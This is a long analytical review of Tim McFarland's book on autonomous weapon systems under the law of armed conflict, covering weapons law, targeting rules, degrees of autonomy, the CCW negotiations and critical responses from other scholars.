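# Tim McFarland's "Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict" (2020)

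## The book, its legal question and its reviewers

Tim McFarland's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Cambridge University Press, 2020) examines what the existing law of armed conflict requires of States that develop, buy or use autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Once someone activates it, an AWS can select and attack targets without further human intervention. McFarland concludes that these systems are machines that people use, that the law poses no insurmountable barrier to them, and that someone remains answerable when they cause unlawful harm.

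Many weapons already do some of their work without human intervention. McFarland expected States to develop that capability much further, and he writes that they hope it will make operations more effective, keep soldiers safer, and reduce crew sizes and costs.

McFarland took a degree in mechanical engineering and worked in information technology before studying law. He based the book on his doctoral thesis at Melbourne Law School, *The status of autonomous weapon systems under international humanitarian law* (2017). He has also worked in the humanitarian law department of the Australian Red Cross. He had moved from the University of New South Wales in Canberra to the University of Queensland by September 2020, when he presented the book in a seminar there. His technical training shows in the book's structure, with a 29-page chapter on how autonomous machines work before the chapters that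 apply the law. Much of that chapter first appeared as a 2015 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. Parts of the chapter on accountability come from a 2014 article he wrote with Tim McCormack, a law professor who also supported him during the thesis.

The Australian Research Council and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported the work. The second grant is relevant because an air force is a likely buyer of AWS. McFarland includes the usual disclaimer that his opinions do not necessarily reflect those of the Air Force.

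### The law McFarland applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It applies equally to both sides, regardless of which had the better reason for fighting. A separate body of law, the *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a State may resort to force, and McFarland assumes that the State using the autonomous weapon system has satisfied it. His introduction describes IHL as a continuing effort to accommodate both States' need to protect their interests by military means when peace has failed and the need to limit the harm they inflict. A new technology can upset this balance by giving one side an advantage and changing the type or degree of harm to the other, and lawyers then have to check whether the old rules are still adequate.

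McFarland's main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. When McFarland wrote the book, 174 States were parties to it, and three more, including the United States, had signed without ratifying. Because a treaty binds only the States that join it, he checks which of the relevant articles restate customary law, which binds all States. Customary law develops from what States do in the belief that the law obliges them to do it.

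Most of these rules are fairly clearly customary law. Every State acknowledges the basic duty in Article 48 to distinguish civilians from combatants. Articles 51 and 52, which protect civilians and civilian objects, also restate custom, though some readers think the Protocol's definition of a military objective is more specific than custom was. Article 57, on the precautions an attacker must take, is more contested. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2000 that it seemed to be customary, because it spelled out older principles and no State appeared to contest it, including those that had not ratified the Protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued the same, but Christopher Greenwood and others have argued that some of the article's provisions go further than custom. The disagreement matters particularly for AWS because a State outside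 the Protocol, such as the United States, owes the duties in Article 57 only so far as they are customary.

Lawyers divide these rules into two groups. Weapons law concerns whether a weapon's nature or design makes it unlawful however carefully anyone uses it. For example, Article 35(2) prohibits weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and Article 51(4) covers weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. Targeting law concerns the use of a lawful weapon in a particular attack. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who aims it at a civilian taking no part in the fighting breaks targeting law.

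Suppose an army stores its fuel in a depot at the edge of a town. The principle of distinction allows an enemy commander to attack the depot, which is a military objective, but not the houses around it. Proportionality bars the attack on the depot if she expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage she expects. No formula exists for that comparison, which depends on what she could foresee beforehand, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach. The duty to take precautions requires her to verify that the depot is a military target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful, for example because a column of refugees has stopped beside the fuel tanks. This last duty is the difficult one to meet with an AWS, since the person who activated the weapon may have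 no part in what happens between activation and the strike.

### What McFarland leaves out

McFarland limits his question to autonomy in the abstract, as a capacity that any type of weapon might have, however engineers achieve it. He uses real weapons and incidents only as illustrations. He reasons, fairly, that nobody yet knows the exact characteristics of future systems. But this approach can establish only what would have to be true of a weapon for its use to be lawful, not that any given weapon meets those conditions.

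He also limits the book to international armed conflict, meaning war between States. He writes that the differences from the law of civil wars are generally not at issue for AWS, and that his conclusions should be "readily applicable" there too. This is probably the least secure of his limits, because a weapon that selects its own targets depends most on the definitions of lawful objectives and combatants, which he gives in a footnote as examples of the less settled concepts in the law of non-international conflict. The limit also matters in practice, since *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, lists Sudan, where the war is largely internal, among the conflicts in which the use of autonomous weapons is causing alarm.

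McFarland also limits his study to the functions of selecting and engaging targets, so he considers a drone's autonomous navigation only if it helps the drone select and engage targets. He assumes that the gun, missile or other munition is not already subject to a special rule. There is no obvious reason to think that adding autonomy to a chemical weapon would lift the ban on it. Anti-personnel mines, which have their own regulations, would need separate investigation.

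The last restriction is that McFarland works from the *lex lata*, the law as it stands, and sets aside the many proposals about what the law should become (*lex ferenda*). Where the meaning of an article is disputed, he tries to use the most commonly accepted interpretation to keep the focus on the technology. This is sensible, but it means that a State with a stricter reading of, say, Article 57 could follow his reasoning at every step and still reach a less permissive result.

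McFarland is, in his own words, "deliberately neutral" on whether States should build AWS at all. He says that his work cannot prescribe that decision, which has to rest on ethics, strategy and politics as well as on IHL. There is no reason to doubt that he intends to be neutral, but a finding that present law can accommodate AWS is more useful to some participants in the debate than to others.

### The Geneva debate and the final chapter

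The debate over autonomous weapons was under way before McFarland wrote. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, had been active since 2012. In 2014, States held a first informal meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. The CCW's *Final report* (2017) records that in December 2016 they set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. When the book appeared in 2020, States had been holding talks for six years and still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was.

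The talks have continued since. According to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 instructed the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to report in 2028, after Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, The News International reported, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the decision left open whether the instrument will be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) notes that any one of the 128 members can block an agreement.

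McFarland's own advice to these States is in his six-page last chapter, *Recommendations* (2020). According to the publisher's summary, the chapter consists of two lists. One gives points from earlier chapters that States could use to define AWS, and the other briefly outlines a regulatory response based on the approaches in the existing CCW protocols.

Those protocols are separate treaties, each on a particular kind of weapon, and each binds only the States that join it. The one on blinding laser weapons, adopted in 1995, is the usual example of a ban that came before the weapon was used. In 2026 the Geneva conference was divided over the choice of form. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 describes the rival papers in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Austria, Brazil and five other States asked for a new protocol, while the United States wanted a non-binding document and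 argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on AWS. McFarland's finding that existing law can cope is close to the American argument, but his model for regulation looks more like the seven States' proposal, at least in form.

On some points, States have moved towards views that McFarland would recognise. In its September 2026 report, which the conference endorsed, the expert group stated that responsibility for using autonomous weapons cannot pass to a machine, and it recommended limits on target types and on the duration and area of operations. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC objected that the group had restated general principles of IHL without agreeing on any prohibitions. It wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

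### Two reviews

The book seems to have drawn few reviews. Courtney Westphal, whose review shares the book's title, takes McFarland's main conclusion to be that IHL "presents no impenetrable barriers" to the continued development and use of AWS. She praises the opening chapter for setting clear boundaries and thinks it should leave readers in no doubt about what he covers and what he assumes. She also praises the chapter on accountability, where he works through an "appropriately abstract" case study, and finds the book well suited to readers who want to consult single chapters.

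Moiz Khan, a research assistant at the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad, also praises the book in his review, *Tim Mcfarland, Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*. He calls the account of the technology lucid and the legal analysis clear, and he credits McFarland with avoiding dogmatic positions. But Khan sees the narrow scope that pleases Westphal as a limitation. He argues that the implications of AWS extend beyond IHL to operational effectiveness, strategy, politics and arms control.

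McFarland says much the same in his introduction, with a very similar list, and explains that one volume could not cover it all. This is a weak criticism of a book on IHL. Khan's complaint that McFarland gives too little space to strategists, policymakers and non-governmental organisations is also weak, because McFarland set aside opinions about what the law ought to be, including those of campaigners and officers. This reasoning does not extend to the views of States, which help to make customary law, but Khan does not say that those are missing.

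Khan is more convincing when he says that the book lacks practical guidance for policymakers and practitioners. The publisher offers the book first of all to policymakers and promises that it describes the measures needed to keep the law effective. Six pages of recommendations, with a regulatory proposal only in outline, do look thin for that purpose. The chapter on targeting law, where a commander would look for help, has 14 pages, compared with 48 on accountability. But Khan also says that policy recommendations are missing, which weakens his case because he lists several in the previous paragraph.

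Khan is probably mistaken about one item on his list, that McFarland recommends a moratorium on the development and use of AWS until States have enacted a suitable legal framework. The publisher's summary of the last chapter doesn't mention a moratorium. The summary is only a few sentences long, but a call to halt development would be an odd omission. Such a proposal would also contradict the introduction, where McFarland declines to say whether States should pursue these weapons, and it is hard to reconcile with Khan's own remark that the book takes no stance for or against them. The rest of Khan's account of the proposed regulation, a new treaty or protocol to prohibit or limit the use of AWS, is easier to reconcile with a chapter modelled on the CCW protocols.

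## Whether an autonomous weapon is a machine or a stand-in for a soldier

McFarland's legal argument rests on the engineering claim that autonomy is a way of controlling a machine. In *Understanding Weapon Autonomy* (2020), the book's third chapter, he writes that autonomy alters the relationship between a machine and its operator but does not sever it. If he is right, lawyers can ask the same questions about an autonomous weapon system that they ask about any other weapon. They may have to ask whether the machine itself can obey the law if it is closer to a soldier.

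### The plant, the control system and the operator

The claim comes from control engineering, and McFarland first set it out in his 2015 article. In that field, the "plant" is the device that someone wants to control. The "control system" is the hardware and software that governs the plant's behaviour, and the "operator" is the person who wants the plant to do something.

In an anti-aircraft gun, for example, the plant is the gun and its mount. With a manual gun, the gunner watches the sky, judges whether an aircraft is hostile, aims, fires, and adjusts when she sees the shells miss. The controls only carry her movements to the gun. With an autonomous gun, a radar tracks the aircraft, a computer compares the track with stored criteria, and motors aim and fire the gun. The operator switches it on and perhaps sets the sector of sky it covers, but she takes no part in individual shots. Her instructions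 go to the control system, which monitors the target and corrects the aim in her place.

McFarland also uses the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making developed by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, and discusses the Harpy, an Israeli drone that destroys radars. The Harpy flies over an area and picks up radar signals (observe), compares them with a library of known signals (orient), selects one that matches (decide) and dives into its source (act). Nobody chooses the particular radar, but people choose the area, the launch time and the contents of the library.

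### Degrees of autonomy

A control system can take over more or less of the operator's work. McFarland reproduces a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1, the operator does the whole job until she hands it to the computer to carry out. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if she approves. At level 6, it selects an action and tells her in time for her to stop it. At level 10, the computer does the whole job and may not tell her. For a weapon, the step from level 5 to level 6 is a large one, because at level 6 the attack goes ahead even if the operator has fallen asleep.

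A single number cannot fully describe a weapon's autonomy, however. The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems framework (ALFUS), from a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore has three dimensions: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the system's independence from people. A sentry gun on an empty border strip and a vehicle that hunts tanks in a city might need equally little human help, but ALFUS would rate their missions and environments very differently. A single weapon's autonomy can also vary. A drone may fly itself while a person approves every shot, and it may switch to another mode when it loses its radio link. McFarland accordingly treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which varies between tasks and over time.

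Many lawyers and officials prefer to separate "automated" weapons, which follow fixed rules, from "autonomous" ones, which supposedly choose for themselves. McFarland rejected this as a legal distinction in 2015. It has little basis in engineering, since people supply the software and instructions for both. Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the ICRC's statement that there is "no clear technical distinction" between the two. It also gives an example of how convenient a strict definition can be. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which let it announce that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry has since softened the definition.

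The book seems to keep McFarland's earlier position, since it describes autonomy as continuous. A month after it came out, he still described self-management, in *Is an Autonomous Weapon System Just a Machine?* (2020), as a capacity that a weapon "may possess to some degree". Khan writes that the book sorts autonomy into four levels, three that depend on whether a person is in, on or out of the loop, and a fourth for full autonomy. McFarland does discuss the loop terms, but as one of seven classification schemes, so Khan has probably mistaken a scheme that McFarland describes for one that he adopts.

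### Which decisions move, and to whom

The law of armed conflict regulates particular decisions. If autonomy is a matter of degree, it is more useful for a lawyer to ask which of these decisions the operator no longer makes, and who makes them instead, than to ask whether a weapon is autonomous. How human-like the machine seems does not matter. A soldier with a rifle identifies her target and decides when to fire. With the Harpy drone, the people who wrote the matching software and filled the library decided in advance what counts as an enemy radar, and the commander who ordered the launch decided where and when the drone would look for one.

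Hughes's doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (2020), describes four layers of human control over an autonomous weapon system. Politicians decide whether to fight with it, reviewers approve it for particular situations, developers decide how it should recognise targets and civilians, and users decide how to use it in an attack. Hughes bases the developers' layer on McFarland's idea of autonomous control.

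Moving a decision from a soldier to a developer also changes the decision. The soldier decides about the person in front of her, while the developer decides about a type of target, perhaps years earlier and without knowing where the war will be. McFarland's model shows who now makes the decision, but it doesn't show that the developer makes it as well as the soldier would.

Some decisions may move from the weapon to other systems. McFarland expects autonomy to spread to systems that support combat without firing anything, and autonomous systems to "collaborate" with soldiers and with each other. If intelligence software has already marked a building as an enemy headquarters, a lawyer who examines only the missile will miss the most important step, which is identifying the target.

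### Brittle software and the Patriot

McFarland's fourth chapter, *Identifying Legal Issues* (2020), deals partly with new ways that complex autonomous machines can fail in combat. Their software can be brittle, meaning that it works well in the conditions its developers foresaw but fails abruptly in others. Testing can find only some of these failures, because a battlefield offers more combinations of weather, terrain, damage and deception than anyone could test. Software that adapts may cope with more of these combinations, but its behaviour is harder to predict. In what McFarland calls a runaway failure, the machine repeats its mistake until someone stops it. A fault may also be present in every copy of the software, whereas other soldiers don't usually share one soldier's bad judgement.

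McFarland's example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April a Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. A task force of the US Defense Science Board later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

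The Tornado case suggests that having a human in the loop doesn't solve the problem. It looks like level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because people approved the launch, but they relied on information on a screen and had little time to check it. McFarland is right that autonomy leaves the operator connected to the machine, but that connection can be very weak. The Patriot is less convincing as an example of runaway failure, because the two errors were ten days apart and had different causes, and no battery kept shooting at friendly aircraft until someone switched it off.

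### Between weapon and combatant

McFarland calls his own side of the debate mechanistic and the other side anthropomorphic. He describes the anthropomorphic side as arguing that an AWS will "step into the shoes" of human operators and take over tasks to which legal duties apply, so States should regulate it more like the people it replaces.

The label is a little unfair, because the best version of the argument does not depend on the machine resembling a person. A soldier has to tell civilians from combatants. If she hands this task to a machine that does it badly, civilians die just as they would if she did it badly herself. It seems odd to judge the machine by the rules for rifles when it is doing work the law requires of a soldier.

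Liu (2012), in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems*, argues that AWS fall between the legal categories of weapon and combatant. He writes that weapons from the arrow to the ballistic missile were passive tools that people directly manipulated, whereas an AWS filters information and reaches conclusions about the use of force. He also thinks "weapon" is the wrong word for a platform that launches other weapons and causes no damage directly. He quotes the German military manual, which defines combatants as persons who may take a direct part in hostilities, for example by performing an indispensable function in the use of a weapon system. Apart from the word "persons", an AWS could fit this definition. Liu does not propose to treat AWS as combatants, because the implications for IHL would be profound and the protections that combatants enjoy presuppose human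 beings. He concludes that IHL will be inadequate until States agree on how to classify AWS and allocate responsibility.

Classification can have practical effects. Liu notes that the United States gave up deploying the Harpy for fear of breaching the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He also cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey's account of the Predator drone. US military lawyers first approved the drone for surveillance. When it later received Hellfire missiles, they said the combination needed no review because the drone and the missile had each already passed. This is Liu's best evidence that lawyers who review weapons one by one can miss a change in how an army fights.

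Liu's point about platforms is weaker. A crewed warship also launches other weapons, and nobody concludes that it is something between a weapon and a sailor. The point also doesn't fit the Harpy, which is itself the munition. Liu accepts the term "weapons system", and the American definition he adopts includes the components a weapon needs to operate, which seems wide enough to cover a control system.

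Hughes starts from a view close to Liu's but reaches a conclusion close to McFarland's. He writes that AWS act as both weapons and fighters, so the law must apply the rules for fighters to their use. But he sees that an analogy with fighters would fail, because nobody can hold a machine responsible. He rejects legal personhood for AWS because he thinks it would shield the people behind them. He classes AWS as weapon systems, treats them as the legal agents of the people who control them, and finds existing law sufficient in most cases.

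McFarland in effect answers the argument from displaced duties by denying that the duties have been displaced. If an AWS is a machine with some capacity for self-management, McFarland writes, the legal questions are whether the State and its armed forces can meet their existing obligations by using it. The standard for soldiers therefore still applies, but to the people who use the weapon. This reading of the law is persuasive. For example, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But the reading leaves open whether those people can fulfil their duties when a machine picks the target.

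McFarland's discussion of categories also covers reasoning by analogy and two US Supreme Court decisions. In *Olmstead* (1928) the Court held that tapping a telephone line was not a search, because the police had not entered the house. In *Katz* (1967) it abandoned that test and held that recording a man's calls from a public telephone booth was a search. The cases are a good warning against forcing a new technology into the nearest old category. But they do not obviously favour the machine view, since the judges in *Katz* gave more weight to what the device did to people than to its physical form.

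### Weapons that learn or plan

On the mechanistic view, control systems are highly capable but, in McFarland's words, "still human-designed". It is less clear that humans designed the system when a weapon relies on machine learning. The developers choose the training data and goal, but the training produces the rule the system uses to recognise a tank, and the developers may be unable to say what that rule is. If the training ends before the army receives the weapon, reviewers can at least test a fixed product, but a weapon that keeps learning in the field may come to behave differently from the version they tested.

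Lundgren and Wood think that such a weapon almost certainly could not pass the necessary tests, and that States might well ban it in advance, but they still regard it as a machine. They say that people make choices, while machines only "execute processes". They therefore object to a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who call an AWS an "artificial agent" that can change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood argue that an agent is something that can bear responsibility, so under this definition AWS would exist only in science fiction. They also argue that the definition would make every AWS unlawful, because nobody could adequately test a system that alters itself. This second argument goes too far, because almost any computer changes its internal states, and Taddeo and Blanchard say only that an AWS *may* also be able to change the rules by which it does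 so.

Planning raises a different problem for McFarland's model. Suppose a commander orders an autonomous system to stop supplies from reaching a town, and the system generates a plan to destroy a bridge. The model can treat the order as the operator's input and the plan as part of the control system's work. But an engineer could draw a lieutenant as a control system with the same boxes and arrows, because she also receives a goal, forms a plan and carries it out. The diagram alone therefore cannot show that the weapon isn't a soldier. The legal difference is that the law places duties on the lieutenant and can punish her if she breaks them.

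For weapons that learn or plan, the machine view therefore still holds as an account of who has the legal duties, but it is less informative about how much control those people really have. Lundgren and Wood call it settled that machines never make decisions in a legally relevant sense, but they also write that "so far" machines can only execute processes. McFarland is similarly cautious and ends by asking whether people might one day see autonomous systems as something other than human-operated machines.

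In *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Copeland (2025) proposes a compromise that would keep AWS within the legal review of weapons but have reviewers consider both weapons law and the targeting rules that the autonomous functions engage. This would address much of Liu's concern without creating a new legal category.

### What a definition should contain

McFarland devotes little more than a page of his final chapter to recommendations on how to define AWS. They touch on the independence of AWS from people and on images of AWS as human-like. A definition that followed these recommendations would presumably describe the control system's tasks and its relationship to the operator, and avoid words that suggest a mind.

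States have moved in this direction. Lundgren and Wood report that the CCW expert group agreed in 2026 to define lethal AWS as systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with resulting loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. A system can meet this definition without being intelligent or understanding intent. Lundgren and Wood consider the definition too broad because it could cover a system that only shoots at missiles, since debris falling on a town can kill people.

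A legal definition also needs a threshold, and McFarland's continuous scale does not supply one. Lundgren and Wood suggest a basic definition covering machine-based weapon systems that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. The quoted condition prevents a faulty weapon from escaping regulation. Drafters could then specify the type of target, which functions are autonomous and the level of autonomy in each, among other details. This suits McFarland's view that autonomy varies from task to task. But Lundgren and Wood leave the level unspecified, as "autonomy of level n", so States would still have to agree on n.

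## Whether autonomous weapons can meet the rules on weapons and targeting

However States define autonomous weapon systems (AWS), an army using one has to satisfy both weapons law, which concerns the system itself, and targeting law, which concerns each attack. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, complains that debates about new weapons, such as the armed Predator drone, often confuse the two. The distinction matters because an AWS that nobody could lawfully use in a crowded city might be lawful to use far out at sea.

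### Accuracy and indiscriminate weapons

In *Weapons Law* (2020), the book's fifth chapter, McFarland notes that no law deals specifically with autonomous weapon systems, so their lawfulness as weapons depends mostly on general rules. One of these is the ban on indiscriminate weapons in Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I. The German V-2 rocket of 1944 is a common example because it could hit London but not a chosen factory there.

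McFarland's main finding here is that lawyers need "an expanded understanding of 'accuracy'" to apply the principle of distinction to AWS. For a rocket, accuracy means how close it lands to the point where someone aimed it. An AWS also picks the object to aim at, so it can hit its aim point exactly and still destroy the wrong thing.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between aiming accurately and choosing the right object. Engineers often express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of the shots land. If the errors follow a circular normal distribution, the chance of landing within a distance r of the aim point is 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²). With a CEP of 10 metres and a distance of 20 metres, this is 1 − 2^(−4), or about 94%. But if the system picks the wrong object 5% of the time, only 0.95 × 0.94, or about 89%, of its shots land within 20 metres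 of the right one. Halving the CEP to 5 metres puts practically every shot within 20 metres of its aim point, but 5% of them still go to the wrong object.

The rate of wrong choices also depends on where the army uses the system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for tanks. On a desert front with 100 tanks and 10 trucks, it would attack about 95 tanks and probably no trucks. On a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 trucks full of refugees, the same system would attack about 10 of each.

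This makes the expanded idea of accuracy awkward to apply in weapons law, which concerns the weapon itself rather than where it is used. If the system attacks tanks reliably in the desert, its users can direct it at a military objective, and Article 51(4) does not make it unlawful in itself. But sending it down the refugee road would break targeting law. Wood (2025) argues that critics such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International hold AWS to a stricter standard than the principle of distinction requires. The principle forbids making civilians the object of attack and attacking indiscriminately, but neither prohibition requires a weapon that never makes mistakes.

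Wood is right about weapons law, but this shifts the difficulty to the commander, who needs to know how often the system will be wrong where she intends to use it. The ICRC (2021) sees this difficulty of anticipating and limiting the effects of AWS as the main risk. If users had no idea what a system would attack, it would probably also fail Article 51(4), because nobody could be said to direct it at anything.

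The ban on unnecessary suffering is less of an obstacle. It goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which States gave up bullets that explode on impact. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, describes the underlying rule as a ban on weapons that needlessly aggravate suffering or make death inevitable. A bullet does the same damage whether a soldier or a computer aimed it, so adding a control system to a lawful gun doesn't normally breach the ban. An AWS might fail to recognise that a wounded soldier is out of the fight and keep firing at her, but other rules forbid that attack.

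### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens, first appeared in 1899 as a fallback for cases that no treaty covers. Under the 1977 version, Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in such cases remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. Some read it narrowly, as only confirming that customary law still binds States on matters that treaties don't cover, while others read it broadly, as meaning that humanity and public conscience can themselves make a weapon unlawful. McFarland finds that the clause does not currently inhibit the development or use of AWS on either reading.

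The narrow reading is easier for him because no customary rule mentions AWS. The broad reading depends on what the public conscience demands, and opponents of AWS think that demand is already clear. They argue that letting a machine choose whom to kill offends human dignity, so the clause forbids it. Saxon regards respect for dignity as the purpose of the whole body of law and argues that handing value-based reasoning to machines damages that dignity. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) holds that ethical concerns and the law both require human control over the use of force.

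But the ICRC also urged States to set limits on autonomy, which suggests it did not think the clause had already set them. About 100 countries also wanted binding rules in 2026. Their support is evidence of public conscience, but a State that asks for a new prohibition usually accepts that present law lacks one. McFarland's finding therefore seems right, though its qualifier "at present" matters because public conscience can change without a treaty.

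McFarland has not dismissed the ethical argument either. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous control is human control*, he wrote that if people find arguments from humanity and dignity persuasive, it may be worth recognising a minimum level of human involvement as a separate requirement. He wanted to keep that question distinct from whether people control the weapon.

### Why people remain involved

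In the sixth chapter, *Targeting Law* (2020), McFarland rejects the view that an attack with an autonomous weapon system would or could entirely lack human involvement. He focuses on targeting procedure: how someone assesses a target's legal status, which precautions an attacker takes, and who is responsible for these tasks.

According to the blog post's fuller explanation, an army that chooses an AWS over an ordinary weapon is choosing a decision process that people wrote into software earlier over a decision that someone makes during the attack. The commander still decides to attack, but her decision may become more like a policy. For example, she may order the destruction of any radar of a certain type in a valley that night, without having a particular radar in mind.

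This is correct but proves fairly little, because humans can be involved in this way without anyone looking at the target before the weapon strikes it. The book does not say that the law requires more at any particular step. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes McFarland's remark that "there do not appear to be explicit requirements" for a human rather than software to complete steps in a targeting process.

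Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, similarly argues that no rule requires a weapon to tell civilians from combatants or to weigh proportionality itself, as long as the effects of the decision to attack are lawful. People have to judge when to allow the use of a particular system, and Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues, who include McFarland, write that the law requires users to be reasonably confident about how an AWS will operate before they deploy it.

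### A Harpy mission in six steps

McFarland uses a six-step targeting process from Ian Henderson, an Australian military lawyer, to explain what people and autonomous systems contribute at each stage. Suppose a commander sends a Harpy drone against an enemy's air-defence radars. This mission is invented for illustration rather than taken from the book, and it follows Sari's account of how the Harpy works.

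**Locate and observe the target (step 1).** The commander's staff use intelligence to choose a search area. The Harpy flies there and searches for radar signals, so nobody needs to know beforehand where the radars are. At this step, Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires the commander and her staff to do whatever is feasible to check that the target is lawful.

**Assess whether it is a military objective (step 2).** The same rule applies. Before launch, the staff decided that the enemy's air-defence radars are military objectives, approved the library of their signals and set how certain a match must be. The Harpy compares each signal it detects with the library. Sari considers this a modest task for a machine because the hostile signal is the feature that defines the category. But the signal carries no information about the surroundings, such as whether a family lives next to the antenna.

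**Take feasible precautions (step 3).** Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires care in choosing means and methods, and humans do almost all of this work. The staff can choose a weapon with a smaller warhead, exclude towns from the search area or shorten the search, and the Harpy only has to stay within these limits.

The fourth step is to assess proportionality under Article 57(2)(a)(iii). The Harpy does none of this assessment, so the commander has to make it before she knows which radar the weapon will find. Suppose that nine of ten likely sites are in open desert and the tenth is on the roof of a block of flats. She should remove the tenth site from the search area, because an attack on the flats would not be justified even if the average harm across all ten sites looked acceptable.

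Step 5 is carrying out the attack. Once the commander has launched the Harpy, it dives at a matching radar without human confirmation. The general duty in Article 57(1) to take constant care to spare civilians applies throughout the operation, including this step.

**Cancelling or suspending an attack (step 6).** Article 57(2)(b) requires those responsible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection or that the attack would be disproportionate. The Harpy aborts automatically if its target radar stops emitting before impact, which is a poor match for this test. An enemy radar remains a military objective when its crew switches it off, so the Harpy may abandon a lawful attack. It would also continue towards a radar that is still emitting after a school bus has stopped beside it.

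Unless someone can watch the attack and stop it, the last step depends on judgements made before launch. The duty of constant care fits badly with the argument that nobody breaks the rule if nobody is watching, because nothing then "becomes apparent". That argument would also reward commanders for knowing less.

### How much human judgement the law requires

McFarland returned to this problem in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), where he argues that people must be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they normally have in an operation. They need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough ability to affect that behaviour when circumstances change.

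McFarland proposes to treat this requirement as risk management, without setting a fixed amount of supervision. The responsible person watches for developments that would unacceptably increase the risk of a violation and responds to them. Some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, McFarland writes, but in practice armies use missiles that nobody can guide in flight and leave mines unsupervised for long periods.

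This is a sensible way to assess the Harpy. A short search over empty desert might need no radio link, while several hours near a town might require a live picture and a way to call off the attack. But the test only works once someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. Mines are also an awkward precedent, because the harm that unattended anti-personnel mines did to civilians led most States to ban them.

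Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, thinks Article 57 requires an analysis but not human judgement, and that autonomous weapons may one day carry out this analysis as well as people do, or better. He points out that the CCW's members have never agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. He also quotes Masahiro Kurosaki's view that the human-centred approach is merely a product of the law's history.

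Jensen is right that this disagreement makes it hard to claim that a prohibition already exists. But his argument still depends on a machine being able to do the analysis. Sari reports near-universal agreement that AI cannot yet make the judgements that proportionality requires, citing McFarland's book among others. The works he cites on this point date from 2016 to 2024, however, so that agreement may not be a safe guide to what newer systems can do.

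Saxon argues that, however good machines become, people should make the decisions in which humanity and military necessity are in tension, such as proportionality assessments. He does not think people need to be involved in gathering information or in instinctive behaviour such as close-quarters combat. An AWS would therefore have to allow people and machines to work together on complex value judgements. On this view, a Harpy could search for radars and match their signals, but a person would have to decide whether destroying one was worth the expected civilian deaths.

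Saxon argues in part that the treaties presuppose human fighters, because they use personal pronouns and refer to "men" and "persons". This is weak evidence, since the drafters had no other kind of fighter to write about. His exception for close-quarters combat is also odd, because an enemy may surrender during such combat, and a machine that failed to detect the surrender would kill someone the law protects.

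Sari starts from the timing of the duty to verify a target. He divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that this particular object is the one to attack. The duty concerns a specific person or object, not a category. For this he cites the *Dragomir Milošević* appeal, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. But when a commander launches a Harpy, nobody has yet found the specific radar it will attack. Sari concludes that the commander cannot complete the duty at launch and that the machine must perform part of it.

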